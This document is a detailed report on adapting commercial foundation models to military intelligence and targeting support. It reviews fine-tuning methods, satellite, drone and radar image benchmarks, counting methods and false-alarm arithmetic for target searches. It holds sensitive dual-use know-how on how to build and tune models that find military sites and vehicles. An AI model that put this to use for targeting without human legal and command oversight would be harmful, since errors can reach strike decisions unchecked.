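# How quickly commercial foundation models can be adapted to military intelligence work

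## Intelligence work, foundation models and what it takes to adapt them

Military intelligence is the work of gathering information about foreign forces and places and turning it into assessments that commanders can act on. Much of it is looking at pictures and reading text. During the 2020s, armed forces began to give parts of that work to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build mainly for civilian customers. These models' training data contains few military radar images and little if any classified reporting, so the models usually need some adaptation before analysts use them. Adaptation covers everything people do to make a general model useful for a particular job, from writing instructions to training it further. It can take anywhere from an afternoon to months, and buying the model and getting security approval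 can take even longer.

### The stages of intelligence work

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes a cycle of six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has four: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. Both describe much the same work under different labels, and in practice staffs move back and forth between the steps. Five stages are enough to show where a model fits into that work: tasking, collection, processing, analysis and reporting.

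Tasking starts from what a commander needs to know. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a broad question about the state of an adversary's air defences, which staff narrow to a specific one, such as where a certain missile battery is now. Collection gathers satellite and drone imagery, intercepted signals, reports from human sources, and public text and video. Processing puts this material into a form analysts can use. Staff prepare imagery, decode messages, translate broadcasts and store the results so that others can find them. In analysis, people combine material from several sources, judge how far to trust each one and draw conclusions. Reporting delivers the result to whoever asked for it, and their next question often starts the cycle again.

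Reconnaissance covers both collection and processing, since it includes operating the sensors and the systems that make their output usable. Targeting draws on every stage. The U.S. Air Force defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Intelligence staff contribute to each of its six steps, finding and identifying possible targets, nominating them, and assessing the damage after a strike. Military lawyers help to check the list of targets against the law of war. "Targeting support" means finding, identifying, ranking and documenting possible targets for the people who decide whether to strike.

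How soon anyone can trust a model depends partly on which stage of intelligence work it is used for. A reviewer can check a translation or a count of parked aircraft against the original, but a judgement about what an adversary intends may stay unconfirmed for months or forever. Processing is therefore the easier place to start, but errors there can still do harm. Under Air Force doctrine, time-sensitive findings from processing, including those for targeting, should go out at once, before analysts have fully compared them with other sources. A model's mistake can therefore reach an operations room without a second source to confirm it.

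### Project Maven and the arrival of general models

In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to bring machine learning into intelligence work. It began with drone video. The military recorded far more of this than its analysts could watch. Developers trained each model on hand-labelled images to do a single task, such as marking vehicles in a frame. By December 2017 the labellers had finished about 150,000 images and expected to reach a million the following month. Google worked on the project under a contract worth an estimated $9 million. Many of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

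Under that approach, every new task required another labelled dataset and another round of training. A ready-made general model can attempt a new task as soon as the user describes it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that this ease of switching separates foundation models from earlier machine learning. A language model built for customer support, for example, can also serve intelligence analysis. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four developers of such models, including Google. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence data and managing targets, now gives its users access to language models. Testers still need labelled examples so that they can score a model against known answers. But a force that buys a general model gives up some control, because it did not choose the training data and may depend on the supplier for new versions and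 for permission to use the model in a particular way.

### What adaptation costs, step by step

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, usually through an exercise that needs no human labelling, such as predicting the next word of a text. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model. Other models run only on servers the supplier controls, so customers can give them instructions and documents but can train them only if the supplier sells that service.

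The least demanding way to adapt a model is to give it a written instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. This takes no training data and no computing beyond what is needed to run the model, but it does require someone who knows the job well enough to describe it. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report to summarise. They judged the results good, even without military fine-tuning. The trial was informal and unscored, and Copilot answered one of their questions differently on another day for no apparent reason.

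In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the instruction, so the model's answer can draw on a report written yesterday. The collection needs no labels, but someone has to digitise it, index it and control who may see what, which is mostly ordinary software engineering. Retrieval is now the default for companies whose models must answer from private documents, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey. The method's weakness, according to the same survey, is that the model will faithfully quote the wrong passage if the search returns one.

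To sort images or messages into fixed categories, a team can leave the model as it is and train a small classifier on its output. The model converts each image into a list of numbers that summarises the content, and the classifier learns which patterns of numbers go with the labels "ship" and "no ship". The team needs one modest computer, someone with basic training in machine learning, and labelled examples, often hundreds or a few thousand. The classifier can use only the distinctions that the model's numbers already capture, which may be too few for images from an unfamiliar kind of sensor.

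Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's behaviour more deeply while leaving its original parameters fixed. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 128 times fewer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also puts the reduction in trained parameters at more than a hundredfold.

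LoRA mainly saves memory. Each training step runs the model forwards to get an answer and then backwards to work out the corrections, and LoRA still has to run the whole model forwards. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore puts LoRA's computation at between half and all of that needed to train every parameter. Memory often determines whether a small team can train a model at all. In an experiment on Bashkir, a Turkic language with little text online, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) used one rented graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning was not feasible on it for models above 2.7 billion parameters, but LoRA with compressed weights still fitted in memory.

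LoRA needs examples of inputs paired with the right answers, and someone who can prepare them and choose sensible settings. Suppliers have taken over some of the technical work. *ALTO* (2026), a paper on running many LoRA jobs efficiently, lists managed services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A team with classified examples can use such a service only where the service is approved to handle them.

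Full fine-tuning trains every parameter on the same kind of paired examples. Even a moderately sized model requires several high-end GPUs and engineers who can run them together. Full fine-tuning also risks what *From Weights to Activations* (2026) and other works call catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out older abilities. LoRA does not protect against this, because the small matrices it adds can still alter the effect of every parameter in the model.

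Continued pretraining trains the model further on its original task, predicting the next word, but with text from the new field. It needs a great deal of clean text but no labels. The model learns more of the field's vocabulary and facts but is not yet good at following instructions, so fine-tuning normally follows.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) evaluates several of these steps on a single defence test. The team, from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, used Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on 107 million tokens (words or parts of words) from public US doctrine and government documents. They then fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers that another model had generated from doctrine and official news, and finally trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Every stage updated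 all the parameters. The test had 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 that required written answers, which a separate model graded.

| Model and adaptation | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, 0–100 | Training in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B off the shelf | 77.3 | 55.2 | none |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 80.9 | 60.4 | none |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point for training | 72.0 | 56.0 | none |
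| The same after continued pretraining | 78.5 | 60.7 | about 4 |
| The same after fine-tuning as well | 85.1 | 63.5 | about 106 |
| The same after training on preferred answers | 86.0 | 64.5 | about 166 |
| GPT-5 off the shelf | 92.2 | 72.3 | none |

The order of the steps is only a rough guide to how much computing each one takes. Continued pretraining can take the most when the body of text is very large, but here it took the least, because 107 million tokens is little by the standards of language models. Most of the computing went into training on questions and answers, partly because the team mixed in hundreds of thousands of general examples to prevent forgetting. Without these examples, the model's average on general tests dropped from 61.7 to 56.0.

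GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, beat the specially trained model without any adaptation. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, since Park and colleagues also used it to decide which questions were sound enough to keep. The test also puts retrieval at a disadvantage. To avoid giving away answers, the team removed the passages behind the questions from the searchable collection, but an analyst would normally want the system to find those passages. Retrieval slowed the model from 0.37 to 3.94 seconds per question. These results suggest that a force that can get a leading commercial model onto its network should start with that model, add retrieval, and train only where that falls short.

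The case for training is stronger where no such model is available, for instance on a laptop without a connection. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) described a model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, built for that situation. They fully fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model of about 20 billion parameters on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and needed more than 40 training runs to find good settings. They compared the result with GPT-5 on four military test sets, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in seven. Those seven are weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because one of the test sets has only 142 questions, and in one of the seven comparisons the company's model made about a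 third more errors than GPT-5. The company also wrote the tests, keeps them secret, and produced most of them with the same kind of automated process as its training data.

A fine-tuned model can also go out of date quickly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three generations of TRACLM, a model that a US Army research centre trained on Army doctrine. The third scored 69.9% on 577 questions from officers' courses, about nine points above a general-purpose version of the model it was built on. Meta's Llama 3, a newer general model of similar size with no Army training, scored 72.9%. Its lead was only 17 questions, and TRACLM still had the higher average across all seven tests, but one new release had erased much of the advantage of Army training on the questions closest to an officer's actual knowledge.

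### Three measures of speed

People who call a model quick to adapt may have any of three periods in mind, and the periods differ greatly in length.

The time to a test result runs from the start of adaptation until the model does the task acceptably in a test. This can take minutes if the model is adapted with instructions alone. Park and colleagues needed about 73 hours of training on two or three GPUs. The last version of TRACLM took 26 hours on four GPUs, or about 72 hours including the time to generate its training examples. These figures cover only the final, successful run. Ruiz and Sell had already spent several months on experiments, and a new team would also have to gain that experience.

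The time to approved use ends when a force has bought the model, connected it to its systems and obtained accreditation, the official security approval to run it on a given network. Good test scores do little to shorten this period. Hickey counts testing in a military setting, compatibility with existing defence systems and the delay itself among the costs of converting a civilian model. During an Army experiment called Project Convergence in October 2022, the analysts who later built TRACLM used T0, a small open-weight model. A commercial service would have been unworkable, partly because few were available and partly because the experiment ran on classified networks.

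The time to known reliability lasts until the people using a model know how often, and in which circumstances, it is wrong on real material. A test can establish this only for data like its own. In the field, sensors, terrain, slang and enemy camouflage change, which causes distribution shift, a gap between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. To find the error rate, someone then has to learn the truth independently and record it, and in intelligence the truth often comes late. Usage figures are a poor substitute. The U.S. Air Force separates counts of activity, such as the number of images taken, from measures of whether the resulting intelligence was valuable. A force that replaces its model with a newer one, as it might be tempted to do after the Llama 3 result, has to repeat at least part of this work. The analysts using T0 learned its limits through use.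 It summarised many documents well during Project Convergence, and they noticed only as they kept working with it that its output faltered on text full of Army jargon and descriptions of equipment.

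## Reading photographs from satellites and drones

Vision-language models learn mainly from photographs taken from the ground at close range, like most photographs on the web. From above, a truck is a small rectangle without visible wheels or doors, and a missile site may be a ring of pale patches in scrubland. Resolution, lighting and the type of sensor also vary widely from one satellite image to the next, as Fu, Liu and colleagues point out in *OmniEarth* (2026).

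Overhead images are also very large, and the objects in them are tiny. *A High-Level Survey of Optical Remote Sensing* (Koletsis, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) reports that images in DOTA, a widely used public collection, measure up to 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, or about 800 million in all. A vision-language model takes in a few million at a time, so software has to shrink the picture first. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *GeoScope* that shrinking a scene 10,000 pixels wide reduces a car from 15 pixels long to two or three. Drones fly lower than satellites, but the problem remains. In the drone images that Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected for *Drone-PUR*, more than 90% of the regions that matter to a question fill less than 1% of the frame.

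An image encoder cuts the shrunken picture into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with the words of the question and writes its answer piece by piece. If the user asks where something is, the model writes the coordinates of a box as text. A car two pixels long makes up a small part of one patch, so the numbers may contain little information about it.

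Specialists distinguish several tasks in reading imagery. Classification labels the whole image, for example as a "port". Visual grounding draws a box around the object a sentence describes, and segmentation assigns every pixel to a category. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single score for "reading imagery" is of little use to an intelligence staff.

### RRS-10K, a test on military sites

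In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 10,738 military-related images from 24 countries. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work at China's National University of Defense Technology. The images come from Google Earth and commercial satellite companies, and show launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports. Experts wrote descriptions of each kind of target. GPT-5.4 then drafted questions and answers from these descriptions and from open sources such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*, and people reviewed the results.

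The team tested 43 vision-language models and nine segmentation models, all off-the-shelf. The 20 tasks range from naming the type of site to outlining an object pixel by pixel. The table gives percentage scores for some of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | Mean of 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of site | 61 | 81 | 82 | 58 | 71 | 50 |
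| Whether an object is present | 86 | 66 | 86 | 75 | 56 | 50 |
| How many objects there are | 59 | 61 | 59 | 37 | 56 | 41 |
| Where a described object is | 50 | 15 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| How two objects lie relative to each other | 93 | 84 | 89 | 88 | 91 | 70 |
| What a facility is for | 40 | 64 | 67 | 41 | 49 | 29 |
| What changed between two dates | 94 | 83 | 87 | 86 | 89 | 68 |
| Questions on images with added noise | 54 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 72 | 54 |

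GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an object was present 86% of the time, but it drew an acceptable box around a described object only 50% of the time. A box was acceptable if it overlapped the true one by more than a set amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second at locating objects with 26%, and most open-weight models scored close to zero. Outlining objects was even harder, and the best of the nine segmentation models averaged a 35% overlap with the correct outlines.

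Models are clearly worse at locating objects than at detecting them, but the size of the gap is uncertain because a random yes-or-no guess is right half the time, while a randomly placed box is almost always wrong. Two much older models, LLaVA-1.5 and VideoLLaMA2, both scored exactly 82.30% on whether an object was present. Their scores would match like this if both models gave the same answer to every question and that answer was right about 82% of the time. If so, GPT-5.4's 86% is only a little better than a model could score without looking at the picture.

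The zeros for locating objects are also suspicious. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.00 despite having the highest average of all 43 models. Developers train their models to write coordinates in different ways, for instance as fractions of the image's width or on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a well-placed box in an unexpected format can count as a miss. This explanation is more likely because a model from a family that scored near zero in RRS-10K, Qwen-VL, located objects well enough in another study. For *Restrict, Don't Retrain*, DiMeola, Walter and Xiao (2026) needed a model that could draw boxes around small objects in drone images, and only Qwen-VL was good enough. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini put the boxes too far from their targets to be useful. DiMeola and colleagues judged the boxes by eye and published no scores. Still, a team choosing a model should test each candidate in the coordinate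 format it was trained to use.

Small differences between models in RRS-10K mean little, because the published results seem to contain copying errors. Each of the five commercial models has a score for estimating areas that is identical to its overall average. Two unrelated open-weight models have identical scores on 18 of 19 tasks. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage in locating objects, because it wrote the first drafts of the descriptions used in that task.

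Some of the larger, more informative differences favour the older model. GPT-5.4 located objects far better than GPT-4o but was worse at naming the type of site and handling noise. GPT-4o averaged 70% across the tasks, and GPT-5.4 averaged 64%. A force that had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 because the newer model was better in general would have lost accuracy on several tasks that its analysts might rely on.

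All the images in RRS-10K have military subjects, so it cannot be used to measure how often a model would mistake a quarry or a warehouse for a military site. That error rate matters a great deal for surveillance. The lack of civilian subjects may also explain why Phi-3-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, scored 97% on a task that includes telling civilian from military facilities, while GPT-5.4 scored 30%. A model that answered "military" whenever it could might do very well on these images.

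### Tests with other images and newer models

Fu and colleagues tested 19 models on 28 tasks with 9,275 images. Some images came from China's Jilin-1 satellites and had not been public, so it is less likely that the models had been trained on them. The models did well on some questions about the whole image but struggled to locate or outline objects precisely, and blur and noise made their answers worse. These results agree with those from RRS-10K, although the images are mostly of civilian subjects.

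The same team also checked whether models were using the pictures at all by asking the questions again without them. On some tasks in existing tests, the models did about as well as before, because the wording and the answer options contained enough clues. Models that researchers had specially adapted to satellite images were also prone to this. An analyst who asks how many launchers are at "this missile site" has already told the model what kind of place it is, and the model may rely more on that hint than on the photograph.

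Developers have since released stronger models than those in RRS-10K. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 35,491 questions about vehicles in drone photographs. The model scored 59.9 out of 100 at a low reasoning-effort setting. The best of 18 models built for robots scored 43.3. GeoChat and VHM, which researchers had adapted to satellite images some years earlier, scored 8.3 and 4.4.

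GPT-6 Astra scored highest on questions about physical size and distance (77) and lowest on questions about the camera's viewpoint and the circumstances of the photograph (39). The models in general still had difficulty recognising a vehicle's make and model. The test uses ordinary cars and its own scoring, so its results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on RRS-10K. They do suggest that newer general models still can't read overhead images reliably, at least when they spend little effort on each question.

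### Counting, and splitting large images

Counting matters in intelligence because a change in the number of aircraft or vehicles at a base can be an early sign of an operation. Deng and colleagues tested vision-language models' counting against known totals. They cropped pieces from DOTA images in which people had already marked every car, truck, ship or storage tank, and asked the models how many there were.

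When counting up to five objects, Qwen3-VL-8B was accurate to within 15% on average. Above five it counted too few, and with more than 160 objects its counts were 57% too low on average. It often gave round numbers. All eight open-weight models in the study undercounted once there were enough objects, most of them from about six upwards. The limit depends on the imagery as well as the model. For ships in one collection of smaller images, Qwen3-VL-8B's counts became badly wrong only above 160.

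Deng and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers. If a view contains *n* objects, the model's expected answer is about *a* × *n*^γ. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *a* was 1.36 and γ was 0.76. Because γ is below one, the answer grows more slowly than the true number. For 100 objects, the formula gives about 45. If software cuts the view into four parts with 25 objects each, asks about each part and adds the answers, the total is about 63. With sixteen equal parts, the total is about 88.

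Cutting an image into smaller parts can make the models overcount, because they report one or two objects on average even in a part that contains none. A fixed grid of 16 tiles therefore gave 2.6 times the true number when the view held only one or two objects. Deng and colleagues split a view only if the model's first answer is above five, or if it is zero and shrinking the image might have hidden small objects. In one of their examples, a view held 33 vehicles, and the model counted 10 before splitting and 30 after.

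This requires no training. On a public test of counting in marked regions of very large images, the full method, which also zooms in on the region, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 16 percentage points. It needs more computing, running the model about ten times per piece of image instead of once. The study covers open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may have a higher limit.

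DiMeola and colleagues also add tools around a general model, this time to improve segmentation. A base model labels every pixel using a list of 150 categories. A vision-language model then identifies which categories are present in the picture, and software gives those categories more weight. Finally, the vision-language model draws boxes around small objects the base model missed, and another program turns the boxes into outlines.

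The overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones rose by about 15 percentage points on two of four sets of drone images and did not change significantly on the other two. One of the latter two sets contained many photographs taken at an angle, and the boxes drifted away from the vehicles towards the horizon. Military drones often film at an angle, so this failure would matter in practice. The gain from the last step is less certain than that from weighting the categories, because the rule for accepting some of the new outlines seems to require knowing the correct answer.

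Despite the paper's title, the base model was trained for one to two hours on a single GPU for each dataset. The system spent most of its running time waiting for the vision-language model, which the team accessed over the internet, allowing up to 20 minutes per request. A military network isolated from the internet would need a local copy of that model.

### What fine-tuning adds

*Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning general models on overhead images is now the main way of adapting them to this field. Few laboratories can afford to design and train a new model from scratch. The survey covers more than 120 public datasets that pair overhead images with text.

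Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL on 175,000 examples from drone images. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by about 18 percentage points for both. Both still trailed the best commercial model on questions that require combining several clues in a picture. Preparing the data took more than 800 person-hours, even though other models wrote many of the first drafts.

Better tools can reduce this labour. For the RSLiveBench-UAV test, software matched photographs of the same vehicle from different angles, so that a person had to identify it only once. Labelling a scene took about 30 minutes in September 2026, compared with 136 minutes when people worked through the images one by one. This works for parked cars that a team can photograph as often as it likes, but the software would have fewer images to match for a foreign missile launcher seen in three satellite passes.

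Some military adaptations need far fewer examples. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) adapted a version of Qwen2-VL with only 2 billion parameters to recognise surface-to-air missile sites. They started from a public list of missile sites compiled by satellite-imagery enthusiasts, and an expert in military imagery checked the pictures. They trained the model, which they later renamed SAMChat, on 101 images of missile sites and 200 civilian images, and tested it on 203 images of missile sites and 100 civilian ones. They asked each model to describe each image in detail and counted a description as an alert if it contained a word such as "military" or "missile".

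| Model | Missile-site images flagged, out of 203 | Civilian images flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o off the shelf | 65 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B off the shelf | 39 | 1 |
| The same after fine-tuning on short descriptions | 97 | 1 |
| The same after fine-tuning on step-by-step explanations | 148 | 4 |
| The same after rewards for correct use of military words as well | 164 | 2 |

The last version found 81% of the missile-site images, about four times as many as the original model did. Köksal and Alatan used four high-end GPUs for fine-tuning and eight for the final stage, which is a modest amount of hardware for a defence ministry. The adapted model is small enough to run on equipment in the field.

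The comparison makes general models look worse at this than they are. Of the 203 missile-site images, 188 are in the test because a much larger Qwen model had failed to mention anything military when it described them. The models also weren't told to look for military sites. When the researchers asked the large Qwen model directly, with no extra training, whether each of their 318 military images showed a military area, it labelled 245 as military, compared with 101 when they asked for a description. They did not report how many civilian images the model would also have labelled as military when asked this way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an analyst could use.

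SAMChat still missed missile sites under camouflage or dense vegetation, and it could mistake industrial facilities and circular fields for missile sites. The civilian test images came from in and around cities, so they probably contained few of the remote mines, farms and radio stations that look most like a missile site from above.

### Rare targets and false alarms

At least half of the images in a test like SAMChat's contain a target, but nearly all the images in a real search contain nothing of interest. A model that scores well on the test may therefore not do as well in a real search.

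Suppose that software cuts satellite coverage of a region into 100,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain a target. The model finds 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles. It correctly flags 90 tiles. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 empty ones, which is 999. Out of 1,089 alerts, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of tiles with a target, *r* the share of targets found and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

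*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The model still saves a lot of time. If an analyst needs one minute per tile, checking the alerts takes about 18 hours, while checking all 100,000 tiles would take almost 1,700. But there are about 11 false alarms for every real target, so the analyst spends more than 16 of those 18 hours on false alarms and may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. Ten targets remain among the 98,911 tiles that the model did not flag, and an analyst can find them only by looking through those tiles or using other intelligence.

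In this example, reducing false alarms helps much more than finding more of the targets. If the model found every target, 9% of its alerts would be right instead of 8%. If its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, 47% would be right. Narrowing the search helps even more. If other sources have identified an area where one tile in ten contains a target, 91% of the original model's alerts are right. The same model can therefore be useful for checking known bases but exhausting to use on a whole province, where most of its alerts would be false.

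SAMChat was tested on too few images to support a calculation like this. Two false alarms in 100 civilian images are consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 7%. If there were 100 targets in 100,000 tiles, between 1% and 25% of SAMChat's alerts would be correct. That range assumes the search area resembles the civilian test images, which is unlikely if the area is remote.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to test it on about 3,000 tiles without targets and get no false alarms. For a model like SAMChat, confirming that each tile is empty could easily take longer than the fine-tuning.

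## Reading radar images

Web-trained models have learned from billions of photographs but few radar images, if any. Radar is therefore a clearer test than satellite photography of whether a general model's abilities carry over to an unfamiliar sensor.

### Why a tank looks different in radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from the echoes of its own microwave pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out the pulses as it flies and records the echoes from many points along its path. Software combines the echoes as if one much larger antenna had received them, producing a far sharper image than the real antenna could. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returned. Many public collections keep only the strength, as a greyscale image.

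In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright dots with a dark patch behind it, rather than the hull, turret and tracks visible in a photograph. The dots come from corners where two plates meet, which send the radar pulse straight back to the antenna. Flat plates that face away from the antenna look dark because they reflect the pulse elsewhere, and the patch behind the tank is dark because the pulse could not reach it. If the tank turns by a few degrees, other corners face the antenna and the pattern changes.

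Radar images also have a graininess called speckle. Each pixel adds up echoes from many small surfaces, which strengthen or cancel one another more or less at random. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard description, in which the measured brightness is *x* = *s* × *n*, where *s* is the true strength of the reflection and *n* is a random number that averages 1. If the image averages *L* independent looks at the scene, the standard deviation of *n* is 1/√*L*. With a single look, the typical error is as large as the signal. Reducing it to 20% takes 25 looks, which usually makes the image coarser.

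Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, estimate that people may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in radar images. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, models trained only on optical images may mistake speckle for ordinary image noise, treat radar shadow as if the sun had cast it, or describe a strong echo in terms of colour.

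### Web-trained models off the shelf

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), published by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is the most direct test of such models on radar. It compared 16 models on ten recognition tasks. The models convert an image into a list of numbers rather than text, and the simplest way to use them is to give a new image the label of the labelled image whose numbers are closest. This requires labelled images but no further training, so it measures what a model can do off the shelf.

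Each image shows a single vehicle. Three of the tasks cover ten types of vehicle, most of them military. Their images come from MSTAR, which US defence agencies collected in 1995 and 1996, and from a related set that pairs real images with simulated ones. The other seven tasks use ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and tractors. In five of those seven, the test images differ from the labelled ones in one respect, such as the background or which side of the vehicle faces the radar.

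Random guessing would average about 5% across the ten tasks. The best web-trained model, a version of Meta's DINOv3 with about 7 billion parameters, averaged 34%. An 86-million-parameter version of the older DINOv2 averaged 30%, so the model with 78 times as many parameters scored about five percentage points higher. A model with only 11 million parameters, which Inkawhich had trained on radar images for a 2023 paper, averaged 60%.

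Inkawhich then trained the 86-million-parameter DINOv2 further on about 110,000 unlabelled public radar images. The model learned to produce similar numbers for different crops and distorted copies of the same image. The model's average rose to 62%. Another version, also trained on 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR's own training set, averaged 80%. Before this training, DINOv2 had grouped the MSTAR-type images by whether they were simulated or real, but afterwards it grouped them largely by vehicle type, which is what an analyst needs.

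Satellite photographs did not have the same effect. Meta trained two versions of DINOv3 of the same size, one on about 1.7 billion web images and the other on about 500 million satellite photographs. The web version averaged 31% and the satellite version 26%. Inkawhich suggests that satellite photographs teach a model about whole scenes, such as fields and street patterns, while web photographs more often centre on an object, as the radar tasks do. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the satellite version also had less than a third as many training images. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that training on overhead views could help with radar. This may still be true for mapping land cover, where the whole scene matters.

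### What cheap adaptation adds

The table gives the average accuracy over the ten tasks, in per cent, for four of the models and four ways of using them. SARATR-X is an earlier radar model from the research group behind ATRNet-STAR.

| Starting model | Closest match, no training | Small classifier on top | LoRA and classifier | Full fine-tuning and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, web images only | 29.5 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 70.5 |
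| SARATR-X | 43.2 | 56.8 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| DINOv2 with 110,000 radar images | 61.6 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| The same with 68,000 more from ATRNet-STAR | 79.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 79.1 |

LoRA raised the ordinary web model from 30% to 72% by training 1.35 million parameters. About 1.24 million of these were in the small classifier, which reached only 48% without LoRA. The last 24 percentage points therefore came from training roughly 110,000 parameters inside the model, or about 0.1% of its size.

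Before fine-tuning, the web model was 32 points behind the version trained on 110,000 radar images. After LoRA, it was less than two points behind. A team with plenty of labelled radar images can therefore start from an ordinary web model and lose little performance. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA for some models and worse for others. Inkawhich used the same training settings for both methods, so full fine-tuning might do better with settings chosen for it.

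These gains came from training on many labeled images. The training set for the 40 civilian vehicles has about 1,700 images of each type. To find out how many a team needs, Inkawhich repeated the training with fewer images and tested the models on the same 40 types under familiar conditions. The table gives accuracy after LoRA, averaged over ten random selections of training images.

| Labelled images per type | DINOv2, web images only | With 110,000 radar images | With 68,000 more from ATRNet-STAR |
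|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8 | 22.1 | 51.7 |
| 50 | 39.7 | 45.5 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 82.7 |
| 250 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| 500 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 96.1 |
| All | 98.8 | 98.6 | 99.4 |

Earlier training on other radar images helped only when labels were very scarce. With 100 or more labelled images per vehicle type, the ordinary web model did slightly better. Training on unlabelled images of the same vehicles helped much more. A model trained this way needed 100 labelled images per type to reach 83%, while the web model needed 250. This approach would suit a force that has many images of the vehicles it cares about but has labelled few of them.

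### New backgrounds and unseen angles

In wartime, vehicles rarely appear in the same surroundings and from the same side as in the training images. The next table shows accuracy on the 40 civilian types when one condition changes. The first three columns of results are Inkawhich's, after LoRA. The last is from *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), by Wu, Huang and colleagues at a radar institute and a state key laboratory in Nanjing. They also started from DINOv2, trained it on 367,285 unlabelled radar images and then used LoRA.

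| What changes between training and test | DINOv2, web images only | With 110,000 radar images | With 68,000 more from ATRNet-STAR | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency band | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Polarisation (the direction in which the waves vibrate) | 87.7 | 84.5 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Steepness of the radar's view | 45.6 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 34.8 | 36.6 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
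| Background | 23.0 | 27.1 | 47.6 | 48.3 |

Inkawhich's best model was right 99% of the time under familiar conditions and at most 48% of the time against new backgrounds. Even the 48% is generous, because some of the 68,000 images the model had seen without labels also appear in the tests with changed conditions. Inkawhich acknowledges the overlap and argues that it can happen in practice, since a force may let a model learn from unlabelled images of an area before searching it. Where a force has no such images, the results for the 110,000-image model are a better guide. That model was right 27% of the time against new backgrounds and 37% of the time on unseen sides of the vehicle.

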